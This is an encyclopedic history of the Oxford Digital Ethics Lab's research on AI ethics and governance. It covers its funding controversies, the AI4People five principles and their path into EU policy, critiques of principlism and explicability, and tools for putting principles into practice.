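# The Oxford Digital Ethics Lab: its research on AI ethics and governance, 2017 to 2023, and what followed

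## How the lab began, who worked there and who paid for its research

The Digital Ethics Lab (DELab) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied the moral problems of digital technology, including artificial intelligence. The philosopher Luciano Floridi led it from its launch in May 2017 until he left for Yale in 2023, with Mariarosaria Taddeo, also a philosopher, as deputy director. It is best known for helping to draw up five principles for AI. Its members also advised governments and companies, which is one reason its funding matters.

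The lab belonged to the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a multidisciplinary department of the university that specialises in the social science of the internet, according to Digital Watch's *Oxford Internet Institute*. Floridi had been professor of philosophy and ethics of information at Oxford since September 2013. *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age*, a case study the university submitted to the 2021 national assessment of research, gives that date.

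The Oxford Internet Institute (2017) announced the lab on 17 May 2017 and gave it the job of increasing the good that digital innovation could do and avoiding or reducing the harm. The ultimate aim was a better information society, "open, pluralistic, tolerant, equitable, and just". The announcement listed artificial intelligence as one of 23 research areas, alongside others such as e-commerce and surveillance. Floridi also promised "independent research, advice, solutions, and strategic options" to interested parties from all sectors, so the lab intended from the start to advise some of the organisations whose conduct it studied.

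### The members and their subjects

*The 2018 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab* (Öhman and Watson, 2019), which the lab published to collect its members' work, covered a wide range of subjects. Taddeo argued that analogies between cyber deterrence and conventional war have limits and that states must move beyond them. Thomas King reviewed the crimes that AI might make possible and the available defences. Corinne Cath wrote about human rights and internet governance, and treated technical design as a political matter. Josh Cowls sorted threats to online privacy by whether they arise when data is collected, analysed or used, and argued that large-scale and small-scale threats at each stage need their own regulatory response.

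Other chapters had less to do with policy. Carl Öhman, one of the two editors, asked what should happen to the data that people leave online when they die. David Watson, the other editor, used microeconomic theory to look for waste in the funding of very large scientific projects such as the Large Hadron Collider. The book also included chapters on the role of mathematics in data science, software developers' use of GitHub and how citizens find out what the law is. Only King's chapter had AI in its title.

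Jessica Morley, who edited the 2020 yearbook with Cowls, studied digital health. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, lists a chapter on how to make the National Health Service's digital systems governable and another on when contact-tracing apps for COVID-19 are ethical as well as legal. Of the later members, Huw Roberts worked on governments' AI policies, and Jakob Mökander worked on ethics-based auditing, a structured check of whether an organisation or system behaves consistently with stated moral principles. A brochure by the Oxford Internet Institute (2021) lists other topics, including data sharing for Alzheimer's patients and the commercial use of dead users' data.

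### One field with three axes

A shared definition of digital ethics united this work. In a chapter of Öhman and Watson's volume, Floridi, Cath and Taddeo defined it as the branch of ethics that studies moral problems of data, algorithms (including AI and robots) and the corresponding practices and infrastructures, such as professional codes and technical standards. They pictured data, algorithms and practices as three axes of a single space, and argued that most real problems involve more than one. Protecting privacy on a social media platform, for example, requires examining how the company collects and shares data, whether users consented and what the provider is responsible for, and may also require an audit of the algorithms. They thought that labels such as "robo-ethics" missed the point, since problems come from what the hardware does with data, software and people.

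They supported this with a method from computer science, the choice of a "level of abstraction", in which the purpose determines which features matter. An engineer who wants a car to be aerodynamic considers its shape, weight and materials, while a buyer who cares about looks considers its colour. By their account, computer ethics began in the 1960s with the duties of the people who design and use computers, shifted in the mid-1980s to the computer as a uniquely malleable tool, and shifted after 2000 to information. They intended digital ethics to cover the whole environment that digital technology creates.

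The axes have no units or scale, so the picture is more useful as a checklist against narrow analysis than as geometry. It does not settle what to do when two values conflict. For that, Floridi, Cath and Taddeo relied on "social preferability", a balance between neglecting ethics and overprotecting rights. Their example of social rejection after ethical neglect was care.data, a failed project to move patients' records from English family doctors into a central database. As an example of overprotection, they cited amendments to Europe's data protection law that would have made medical research harder.

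The lab also thought ethicists should put their results to practical use. Öhman and Watson wanted a "translational" ethics that would turn theoretical analysis into regulation and guidance, as translational medicine turns findings in biology into therapies. The analogy is incomplete because a new therapy has to pass clinical trials before doctors adopt it, and Öhman and Watson named no comparable test for a policy that starts as ethical analysis.

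### The 2016 map of concerns about algorithms

The lab started with some work published before it was founded. In 2016 Brent Mittelstadt, Patrick Allo, Taddeo, Sandra Wachter and Floridi published a map of six ethical concerns about algorithms, which members of the lab kept using. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) restated the six concerns with illustrations, several from work published after the map.

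| Concern | What can go wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | The output is a probability, and people act on it as if it were certain | A credit-scoring algorithm that is right 99% of the time still misjudges one applicant in a hundred |
| Inscrutable evidence | Nobody can see how the system reached its output | A "black box" system is hard to monitor, control or correct |
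| Misguided evidence | Conclusions are only as reliable and neutral as the data | COMPAS, which US courts use to predict reoffending, did no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice |
| Unfair outcomes | The effects fall disproportionately on one group | Predictive policing leads to more arrests of people of colour |
| Transformative effects | Profiling erodes autonomy and privacy | In a study of more than 1,000 apps, free ones asked for far more personal data than paid ones |
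| Traceability | It is hard to say who is responsible for a harm | It may be unclear who answers for a death that a self-driving car causes |

Some of the illustrations fit their categories only loosely. Morley and colleagues count all of the credit algorithm's errors as wrongful refusals, though some would be loans to people who cannot repay. The COMPAS result shows that the tool performs poorly, but not that its data are the cause. The categories were still in use in 2020, when Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, including Cowls, Morley, Roberts, Taddeo and Floridi, based the lab's review of the ethics of algorithms on the 2016 review.

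### Soft ethics

Floridi (2018), in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, distinguished two uses of ethics. Hard ethics is moral argument used to make or challenge law, such as the arguments against apartheid legislation or for Iceland's rule that employers must prove they pay men and women equally. Soft ethics covers the same values and duties but concerns what people ought to do beyond what existing law requires, without trying to change that law. Floridi (2021), in *The End of an Era*, gave the example of an employer who pays staff more than the legal minimum.

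In both soft and hard ethics, "ought" implies "can", because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In soft ethics, "ought" also implies "may", meaning that the law already permits whatever one should do. This second inference fails in hard ethics, and Floridi named the failure after Rosa Parks, who was right to keep her bus seat although the law required her to give it up.

Floridi argued for soft ethics on the grounds that law, like the rules of a game, determines which moves are legal but not which of them are good. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has 99 articles, but still leaves grey areas and competing interests for a company to weigh. He thought soft ethics was the wrong tool where governments or companies disregard human rights, and he named China, North Korea and Russia. Even where the state respects rights, he argued, an unacceptable law calls for hard ethics.

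The distinction is clear in theory, but Floridi conceded that the two are often inextricable in practice. Companies' motives are a harder problem. Soft ethics relies on companies to do voluntarily what no regulator will make them do, and they may prefer it because it delays regulation. In 2019, it became a public question whether researchers funded by those companies could judge them freely.

### Money from industry

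In June of that year, Williams (2019) reported the results of a two-month investigation for the New Statesman in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*. Data obtained under freedom of information law showed that Google had given the University of Oxford at least £17m over five years. Much of the university's Google funding went to technical research. The £17m covers the whole university and does not show how much reached the OII or the lab.

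Google and its sister company DeepMind had supported OII work on the ethics of AI, the civic responsibilities of technology firms, and the auditing and transparency of automated decisions. The OII refused to tell Williams how much its individual Google grants were worth. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell called Google a key funder of the institute. An OII spokesperson replied that only a small proportion of its funding came from business, that it published the names of its corporate supporters, and that outside money did not compromise the "value or integrity of the research output".

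The investigation went into most detail about individual researchers. In January 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi published an article arguing that EU data law gives people no right to an explanation of decisions that machines make about them. According to the OII's website, the three received a Google grant for work on the principles and policies behind the debate on auditing such decisions, and the OII said the money had made an internal workshop at Google possible. In Williams's account, the article came before the grant. Both the article and the 2016 map predate the lab. Later in 2017 DeepMind agreed to fund a project on explainable algorithms, which Wachter led and which also supported some of Mittelstadt's work.

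Williams found two papers by Wachter and Mittelstadt that did not acknowledge DeepMind's funding, although they were published after the DeepMind project began and covered a closely related subject. Other academics told Williams that researchers would normally disclose funding in such a case. The OII pointed to four articles that did acknowledge Google or DeepMind, all written or published in or after April 2019, and noted that Wachter and Mittelstadt had recently criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation. That is a fair reply to the suspicion that the money bought favourable conclusions, but it does not explain the missing acknowledgements in the two papers. Those omissions are hard to reconcile with a university spokesperson's statement that publications "will always acknowledge" their funders.

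The wider evidence on industry funding also has limits. In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, an American pressure group, claimed that Google had funded, in some form, 329 papers on policy matters of interest to the company. According to Cherwell, the campaign found that authors had not disclosed the money in 66% of cases, but that the Oxford academics involved had. The campaign had itself taken money from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court. A later study compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It estimated that 58% of the North American AI ethics faculty surveyed were "looking to Big Tech for money", according to the New Statesman (2021). That figure shows how common such ties are but does not measure their effect on the research.

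Lina Dencik of Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab told Williams that academics under pressure to raise outside money become dependent on the companies that supply it. This dependence could be a problem even if nobody falsified a result, and disclosure alone would not solve it. Google replied that it funds individual pieces of research and that grant holders often publish work it disagrees with. Oxford confirmed that it had not turned down any offer from Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple or Microsoft in five years.

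The Oxford Internet Institute's list of funders, in a version dated August 2025, covers the whole department, and no separate list for the lab appears to be public. It is therefore unknown how much of the lab's research was paid for by industry. The institute's staff profile, *Professor Luciano Floridi*, lists Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Tencent among the companies the lab's director worked with. Outside the lab, Floridi also advised the UK's data protection regulator, sat on the board of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and belonged to the European Commission's expert group on AI.

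### Google's advisory council

Floridi had served on the council Google set up in 2014 to consider the "right to be forgotten", which lets Europeans ask search engines to remove links about them. In March 2019 Google named him to a second body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) listed eight members, who were to meet four times that year and advise on questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Members were to speak for themselves and not for their institutions, so Floridi did not represent the lab, although Google mentioned it when introducing him.

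The council lasted just over a week. Critics objected to one of its eight members, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and the foundation's positions on immigration and climate change. According to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019), one member declined the invitation within days and almost 2,500 Google employees signed a petition for James's removal. Floridi said he had not known beforehand who the other members would be, backed the campaign and said that Google had "misjudged" what representation meant. But he stayed on, writing that he was not convinced by "resigning before even trying". Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

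Bryson, another member of ATEAC, recalls in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that the council planned to spend an entire day of its first meeting testing Google's draft policy on face recognition. The meeting never took place, so nobody found out whether outside advisers could have changed that policy.

By November 2021 Floridi's judgement was much harsher. In *The End of an Era* he called the council "blatantly ill-conceived" and cited it, with the Cambridge Analytica scandal at Facebook, as evidence that self-regulation had failed. He had often argued for self-regulation and still thought it had been worth trying, but he blamed top executives for being unwilling or unable to change how their companies behaved. He now wanted law to replace self-regulation, "the sooner, the better". He still saw a role for soft ethics where the law is absent, ambiguous, or clear and morally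 sound. Those cases include nearly everything the concept covered before, but he no longer hoped that the industry as a whole would act on it unprompted. The one collaboration with industry from those years that he defended was the European Commission's expert group, which he credited with the ethical framework for the EU's AI Act.

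## Five principles for AI and their use in European policy, 2018 to 2019

Much of the framework that Floridi credited to the European Commission's expert group came from an earlier project he chaired. That project, AI4People, began in February 2018 as an initiative of Atomium-EISMD, a European institute concerned with science, media and democracy. Its scientific committee had 12 experts, and Cowls served as rapporteur. *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) presented the results that November: four opportunities that AI offers, the risks that go with them, five principles and 20 recommendations.

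The committee looked for what the many existing lists of principles had in common because it did not want to add another. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, warned that organisations might "shop" among the lists for the one they found most appealing.

### From six documents to five principles

The comparison covered six documents:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference in January 2017 under the auspices of the Future of Life Institute
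- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, from the University of Montreal (November 2017)
- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE (second version, December 2017)
- a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, or EGE, which advises the European Commission (March 2018)
- five principles from the House of Lords committee on AI (April 2018)
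- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups

Floridi and Cowls looked for recent documents about AI's effect on society as a whole, from reputable bodies with at least national scope. They left out five of the 23 Asilomar principles because they were about the conduct of research, and kept only three of the Partnership's eight tenets because the rest concerned the organisation's own objectives. That left 47 principles, 18 of them from Asilomar. All six documents came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies, and Floridi and Cowls acknowledged that the framework needed views from elsewhere, especially China.

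They then compared the 47 entries with the four standard principles of bioethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. These fitted well but did not cover the demand that people be able to understand AI and hold someone to account for it, so they added a fifth principle, explicability. Cowls and Floridi had already drawn the same five principles from 44 entries in the first five documents in *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, published in June 2018. The Partnership's three tenets, which brought the total to 47, also fitted, but three entries are a weak test of such broad headings. Neither the 2018 nor the 2019 article explains who sorted the entries or whether anyone checked the sorting.

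### What the principles mean and what went under each

Beneficence means that AI should promote the well-being of people and the planet and preserve human dignity. All six documents include a similar principle, but they differ on whose well-being counts. The Montreal Declaration includes "all sentient creatures", the IEEE gives priority to human well-being, and the EGE adds future generations. Applying the Montreal and IEEE principles might therefore lead to different conclusions about using AI to make factory farming cheaper.

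Non-maleficence means preventing harm, whether from accidental overuse of AI or deliberate misuse. Privacy is the main concern, and five of the six documents give it its own principle. The same heading covers Asilomar's warnings about an AI arms race and about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable. All of these could hurt people, but a leak of medical records and a machine that improves itself beyond human control differ enormously in scale and likelihood, and a data protection regulator could address only the leak.

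Floridi and colleagues also placed Asilomar's call for caution about "upper limits on future AI capabilities" under non-maleficence. It fits less well there, because Asilomar's text advises against strong assumptions about where those limits lie, which concerns forecasting and only indirectly harm. The five headings alone don't show that one of the source documents took very capable future AI seriously.

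The principle of autonomy needed more adaptation for AI. Patients usually lose autonomy against their will, for example when illness takes away their capacity to decide, whereas people who use AI hand over some decisions willingly. Floridi and Cowls therefore proposed a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people should keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. They may give up others for overriding reasons, such as efficacy, but should always be able to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

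This model suits the pilot better than it suits a loan applicant assessed by a bank's algorithm, because the bank chooses to delegate the decision and the applicant is affected by the result. The sorting of statements under principles is also debatable. Floridi and Cowls counted the House of Lords committee's view that nobody should give AI the power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings" as a statement about autonomy, though it would fit at least as well under non-maleficence.

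They recognised that the power to delegate is unequally distributed and addressed this under the principle of justice, which covers using AI to correct past wrongs such as discrimination, sharing its benefits, and preventing new harms to existing social structures. Only the EGE wanted to protect "solidarity", meaning systems of mutual help such as social insurance. These aims can conflict. If an insurer used AI to price each customer's risk exactly, it might end some unfair treatment of groups but undermine the pooling of risk that solidarity requires.

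Explicability combines intelligibility, which means that experts and lay people can understand how a system works, with accountability, which means that it is clear who is responsible for the way it works. Floridi and Cowls argued that the other four principles depend on explicability, because people who do not understand a system cannot tell whether it does good or harm, decide sensibly what to delegate to it, or know whom to hold responsible when it fails. The need for explicability is greater because a small fraction of humanity designs technology that affects almost everyone else.

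Both articles report this fifth principle, explicability, in all six documents, under names such as "transparency" and "intelligibility", but neither quotes a Montreal entry for it. They also differ on the EGE's term, which is "accountability" in the 2018 article and "transparency" in the 2019 article. This difference does not change the count, because explicability is broad enough to include both.

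Floridi and Cowls concluded that the five principles capture all 47 entries. The list works well as an index of subjects but is weaker evidence that the documents' writers agree. Floridi and Cowls cautioned that similar terms often meant different things, and their table lists only three of the five principles for the IEEE and four for the Partnership. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena compared 84 documents in a larger review in 2019 and found no principle that appeared in all of them. According to Morley and colleagues, the themes that appeared in more than half were transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, which leaves out beneficence and autonomy.

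### Opportunities, risks and 20 recommendations

The committee meant the principles to support practical proposals. It started from four opportunities, each with a corresponding risk.

| Opportunity | Illustration | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| People can realise more of their potential | Automation frees time, as the washing machine did | Old skills lose their value too fast, and the costs fall unequally |
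| People can do more | AI extends human agency, as engines did | Nobody takes responsibility for systems that seem beyond understanding |
| Societies can achieve more | Preventing disease, improving transport | People delegate too much and can no longer monitor or correct the systems |
| People can cooperate better | Coordinated action on climate change | Constant nudging changes people's behaviour to suit the machines |

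Floridi and colleagues also considered the losses from underusing AI because of fear, under-investment or heavy-handed regulation, and pointed to the public backlash against genetically modified crops. They took "use" to mean only good applications and classed harmful ones as overuse or misuse, so underuse is a loss by definition. Regulators still have to determine whether a given application is good or harmful.

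Three of the 20 recommendations are that policy makers assess existing arrangements, for example by checking whether national courts can compensate people harmed by AI. Eight are for new institutions, procedures or methods. Six concern financial incentives, including for research on public attitudes, and three are to support codes of conduct, company boards and education.

The most ambitious proposal was an EU oversight agency, like the European Medicines Agency, to evaluate AI products scientifically and supervise them. A monitoring system would track products after release, as happens with drugs. Another recommendation was to set up audits to detect unwanted consequences such as unfair bias, and a scheme, perhaps run with insurers, to share the burden of severe risks.

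The committee suggested helping people harmed by AI through an "AI ombudsperson", a guided complaints process and compulsory liability insurance for some classes of product. Insurers would charge more to cover unreliable systems, which would raise the price of those systems relative to safer competitors.

The committee recommended a new regulator, self-regulatory codes for the professions, and special zones with lighter rules for testing AI. One could defend each recommendation by appeal to the five principles, so it is hard to derive the committee's choices from them.

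### From five principles to four, and then to seven

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) published draft guidelines in December 2018, a month after the AI4People article. The draft received more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust.

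The European Commission's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* listed all five principles, with beneficence first. The final version has four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence appears only indirectly, in "societal and environmental well-being", one of the seven specific requirements that the HLEG based on its principles.

In May 2019, forty-two countries adopted AI principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's list, which *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) presents alongside the HLEG's, splits explicability into two principles, one covering transparency and explainability and the other covering accountability.

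The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its recital 27 refers to the HLEG's guidelines and lists their seven requirements as non-binding principles: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The recital does not mention AI4People. Recitals explain a law's purpose and create no duties by themselves.

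AI4People states on its website that the HLEG "adopted" its framework in 2019 and that the framework "underpins" the process that led to the AI Act. "Adopted" is accurate for the draft guidelines. Floridi and Cowls's phrase "largely adopted" is more accurate for the final version, although they still credit the HLEG with all five principles in their table. The best textual evidence of a link is the word "explicability", which the AI4People committee chose to cover various other terms and which the HLEG kept.

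The overlap in membership helps to explain how the ideas reached the HLEG. Floridi chaired AI4People's committee and sat on the HLEG, as he disclosed in 2019. Three of his co-authors, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, were also HLEG members. The HLEG's choice was therefore not an independent endorsement. Floridi and Cowls's table has the same problem. It shows all five principles recurring in three later documents, from AI4People, the HLEG and the OECD, but the AI4People document is the framework itself, Floridi helped to write the HLEG's, and by their own account the HLEG's document influenced the OECD's.

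The statement about the AI Act is stronger than the texts support. The five principles can be traced through the HLEG to recital 27, but the Act's binding duties, including its conformity assessments, depend mainly on how risky a system is.

### The dispute over "red lines"

The HLEG's members agreed on principles but not on which uses of AI to forbid. The HLEG asked Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of its few ethicists, to work with a machine learning expert on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They consulted other experts for six months. Metzinger told Williams that the proposals included bans on autonomous lethal weapons and on social credit scoring like China's.

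According to Metzinger, "various industry representatives and others" then insisted that the phrase "red line" could not appear in the document. The final text called these matters "critical concerns". Around half of the HLEG's 52 members represented industry. DigitalEurope, a trade association that represented Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, denied that the group was biased towards the industry. One of its employees, Patrice Chazerand, co-wrote the AI4People article.

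Metzinger is one participant with a clear position, and the words "and others" suggest that the opposition was wider than industry. But the change of wording is documented, and it was substantive because a concern, unlike a red line, can be weighed against benefits. DigitalEurope's denial is about the group's composition and does not contradict Metzinger's account of who objected to the phrase. The AI Act later prohibited certain forms of social scoring, so at least one of the two proposals was not too extreme for European law. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

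### Whether principles can work outside medicine

The dispute illustrates a problem that Mittelstadt (2019) described the same year in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. Everyone on a committee can endorse "prevention of harm" while disagreeing about which harms justify a ban. The criticism came from a colleague at the OII who had led the 2016 map of concerns about algorithms. Mittelstadt accepted that AI principles resemble those of medical ethics but argued that AI development lacks four things that make medicine's principles effective.

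Medicine has a common aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal or professional obligation to put the patient's interests first. Developers in private companies owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of professional norms. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847 and has revised it since, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to specific rules for research. The codes of the main computing associations are short and theoretical by comparison.

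Doctors can also use ethics committees and precedents to apply principles to particular cases. A developer who starts from "be fair" has to make a new moral choice at each step towards a technical requirement, and everyone's agreement on fairness does not justify any of those choices. The last difference is accountability, since a doctor who behaves badly can lose the licence to practise, while a software engineer expelled from a professional association can usually carry on working.

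Mittelstadt cited a study which found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of professional codes found that simply having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Among other remedies, Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

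The lab replied in *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021), which Floridi co-wrote. The paper rejects the charge that principles are too vague to be useful. It compares them to a constitution, which provides a foundation and leaves details, such as the regulation of medical appliances, to legislation, and is not criticised for doing so.

The analogy with a constitution answers Mittelstadt's objection about vagueness well, but not the rest of his case. A constitution works because legislatures fill in the details and courts enforce them. The five principles came with neither, which is the gap Mittelstadt had identified. Morley and colleagues also took encouragement from medical and research ethics, where people have put abstract principles into practice, but Mittelstadt attributed that success to conditions that AI lacks.

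The lab had already conceded part of this in 2019, when Morley and colleagues called the consensus on principles "fragile" because the lists differed in wording and had no legal force, so any company or country could switch to a more convenient set. Mittelstadt has the stronger argument on the need for institutions. He had also said he would change his mind and count the approach as a success if AI ethics led to regulation that gave developers clear duties towards users.

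### Is explicability a principle at all?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, criticized explicability, the principle that the lab had added to the four principles of bioethics. The first objection is that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and its possible harm, not on who or what makes the decision. Robbins would ask a daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Robbins thinks requiring AI in general to be "explicable" is as odd as requiring it of children.

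The second objection is that the principle would rule out useful systems that carry little risk. Robbins describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software detected cardiac arrests with 93% accuracy, against 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that such a system should be judged on its accuracy, since a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than without the software. In a footnote, Robbins admits an exception, which is that operators might come to trust the software so much that they miss cases they would otherwise have caught.

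The last objection is the "catch". If a bank's system explains why it refused a loan, somebody has to check whether the reason is acceptable, such as high debt, or unacceptable, such as skin colour. But Robbins argues that if people already know which reasons are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and do not need machine learning.

The first two objections are weaker against AI4People than against a blanket rule, because Floridi and colleagues asked for explanations from systems that make "socially significant decisions". Robbins anticipated this and replied that such a qualification turns the principle into a list of decisions that need explaining, which isn't specific to AI. That seems right, though it is more a reason to reword the principle than to drop it.

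The catch is less convincing, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones in advance or say how much each should count. A bank may know that skin colour is unacceptable and still learn from data how debt, income and savings together predict repayment. Robbins's own example of skin cancer supports this, since doctors find it difficult to describe what a malignant mole looks like. The objections also concern intelligibility much more than accountability, since a hospital can name the person responsible for a system that nobody fully understands.

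The lab made a related concession before Robbins's article appeared. Prompted by an anonymous reviewer, Morley and colleagues wrote that explicability is a "second order principle", important because it is linked to the other four, rather than a moral principle like them. They added that an explicable system could still damage autonomy, and that in national security avoiding harm might matter considerably more than explicability.

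The original article had suggested this by describing explicability as "enabling the other principles". If explicability matters because it supports the other principles, then how much explanation to demand should depend on what is at stake, which is close to what Robbins wanted. The framework would then consist of four principles and a means of applying them, although the lab continued to present five. The wider debate about when to demand explanations has continued in *Minds and Machines*, which published both AI4People's framework and Robbins's objections. The most recent contribution is Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), on the reasons for requiring explanations.

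## Putting principles into practice: design tools, outside review and audits, 2019 to 2022

An organisation can endorse all five principles and behave no better than before. In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, Floridi (2019) described five ways this happens. He published the article seven weeks after Google dissolved its advisory council, and cited the council's closure among the debates in which these problems had come up.

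Ethics shopping, which Floridi and Cowls also warned about, means choosing or adapting principles to fit what an organisation already does. A company that profits from tracking its users could, for example, pick principles that give little weight to privacy. Ethics bluewashing, the digital version of greenwashing, means using misleading claims or superficial measures to make an organisation look more ethical than it is. Floridi's examples include advisory groups that are powerless or not critical enough. Ethics lobbying means using ethics to delay, weaken or avoid necessary legislation, as when an industry offers a voluntary code hoping that legislators will drop a bill.

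The European Commission coined "ethics dumping" in 2013 for the export of unethical research to countries with weaker rules. Floridi extended the term to importing the results. For example, a European company might train a face recognition system abroad on personal data that EU law would not let it use at home, then deploy the system in Europe without penalty. Ethics shirking means putting less work into ethics wherever the return on that work seems lower. Floridi suggested the gig economy as an example within rich countries.

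He proposed remedies for all five. A shared public standard, such as the HLEG's guidelines, would make shopping more obvious, and certifying products could expose bluewashing and show where a system came from. He recommended good legislation to counter lobbying and a clear allocation of responsibility to counter shirking. Most of this requires someone outside the company to check its claims. Shopping and bluewashing are also hard to prove, because Floridi defined them partly by motive. Two companies may publish the same principles, one sincerely and the other to excuse its existing conduct, and an outsider who reads only the documents cannot tell which is which.

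### A grid of tools for developers

Some companies fail to put principles into practice simply because their developers do not know what the principles require of them. In *From What to How*, Morley and colleagues cited a survey in which 79% of technology workers wanted practical resources to help with ethical questions. The researchers set out to find what resources already existed for people who build machine learning systems, which learn patterns from data.

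They hoped to encourage pro-ethical design, which prompts people to make a considered choice without removing any options. They illustrated this by comparing a speed camera with a speed bump. A driver in an emergency can speed past the camera and accept the fine, whereas the bump slows everyone, including ambulances. The camera still favours rich drivers, because a fixed fine matters less to them.

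Morley and colleagues built a grid with the five principles as rows and seven stages of development as columns: making the business case, design, obtaining data, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. They searched Scopus, PhilPapers, Google and a preprint server in February 2019 to fill the 35 cells, and kept adding new results until mid-July. The original searches returned over 1,000 results, and the researchers checked whether each was relevant, whether developers could act on it and whether it applied across industries. They reviewed 425 sources, some of which were background theory rather than tools.

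A bank's credit-scoring system shows how a developer might use the grid. In the cell for beneficence and the business case, the bank has to link the system to a clear benefit and consult the people it will affect. Under non-maleficence, it has to look for errors and social bias when it obtains data, and it could use a "data minimiser", a program that removes information the model does not need.

Suppose that, at the testing stage, the system assesses 10,000 applicants and is right about 99% of them, making 100 errors. The same accuracy could mean that 100 people who would have repaid are refused loans, or that 100 people take on debts they cannot repay and the bank loses money. The errors could also be concentrated in one group. If 1,000 of the applicants belong to an ethnic minority and all 100 errors fall on them, the system is wrong about one in ten members of the minority and about nobody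 else. And if only 100 of the 10,000 applicants would default, a system that approved everyone would also be 99% accurate. To meet the principle of justice, the bank needs to know how many errors of each kind the system makes in each group.

Morley and colleagues held that it makes sense to call one algorithm fairer than another but not to call an algorithm fair or unfair in absolute terms, just as an object is fast only relative to something else. This is a useful warning against certifying algorithms as fair, but the claim goes too far, because a credit system that refused every woman would be unfair whatever other algorithms did.

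The tools were spread very unevenly across the cells. Explicability at the testing stage had the most tools, and most of these were statistical methods, such as LIME and SHAP, that estimate after the fact how much each input contributed to a result. Morley and colleagues doubted that these methods give people meaningful explanations. They were also wary of counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what would have changed the decision. A mortgage lender that refused someone because of her gender could truthfully say that a much higher income would have secured the loan, without mentioning her gender.

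Almost all the tools for beneficence belonged to the planning stages, so developers could get help deciding what good a system should do but little help checking later whether it did. There were few tools for the deployment stage. Few tools assessed a system's effects on individuals, and even fewer assessed its effects on society. Researchers had done little work on how people turn a prediction into a decision, which matters for autonomy when a loan officer sees a score and must decide whether to overrule it. Non-maleficence had tools at every stage, but in the example Morley and colleagues gave, the entries for four of the seven stages concern privacy.

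Most of the tools were also hard to use. They came with little documentation and required considerable skill, and it was unclear what difference they made. The review left out industry-specific tools and tools that companies keep private, so an empty cell does not prove that nothing existed. But getting people to use such tools has remained difficult. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, a later review of 17 articles from 2020 to 2023, found that barriers to adoption were one of the two main themes in the literature. Individual articles in that review covered up to 121 practical approaches.

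### Ethics as a Service

By 2021 the lab had concluded that tools alone would not be enough to put principles into practice. In *Ethics as a Service*, Morley and colleagues judged almost all the tools either too flexible or too strict. A flexible tool would let a bank choose whichever definition of fairness its system already meets, which invites ethics shopping. A strict tool would impose one definition even where society has not agreed on it, and could not adapt to the differences between a hospital and a school.

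Many tools also detect a problem, such as biased data, without helping to solve it. Developers tend to treat them as a one-off test. Morley and colleagues wanted companies to keep asking whether they are building the right system (validation), whether they are building it the right way (verification) and whether it still works as it should once in use (evaluation).

Deciding who should do the checking was similarly difficult. Outside auditors often lack access to a company's data and typically arrive after the system is in use. Internal auditors have access but also a conflict of interest. The lab's compromise, Ethics as a Service, divides the work between an independent board and the company. Its name comes from cloud computing, and it follows the model in which a provider supplies a platform on which the customer builds its own software, rather than running the whole application or supplying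 only basic infrastructure.

| Task | Independent board | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Develops a code together with those it may affect, and reviews it regularly | Defines what each principle means for its own product |
| Tools | Evaluates tools and approves a list | Chooses tools from the list and uses them |
| Checking | Sets the process and audits the company's conduct as well as its products | Reviews the product at all three stages and publicly justifies its decisions |

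This arrangement still leaves the company with considerable power. A bank that defines fairness for its own product can pick a convenient definition, and the board would have to catch this at the audit. The board's independence is also limited, because although its members may not be employees, they need to be close enough to the company to see its data and code, if necessary under non-disclosure agreements. A member who has signed one may be unable to tell the public what the board finds.

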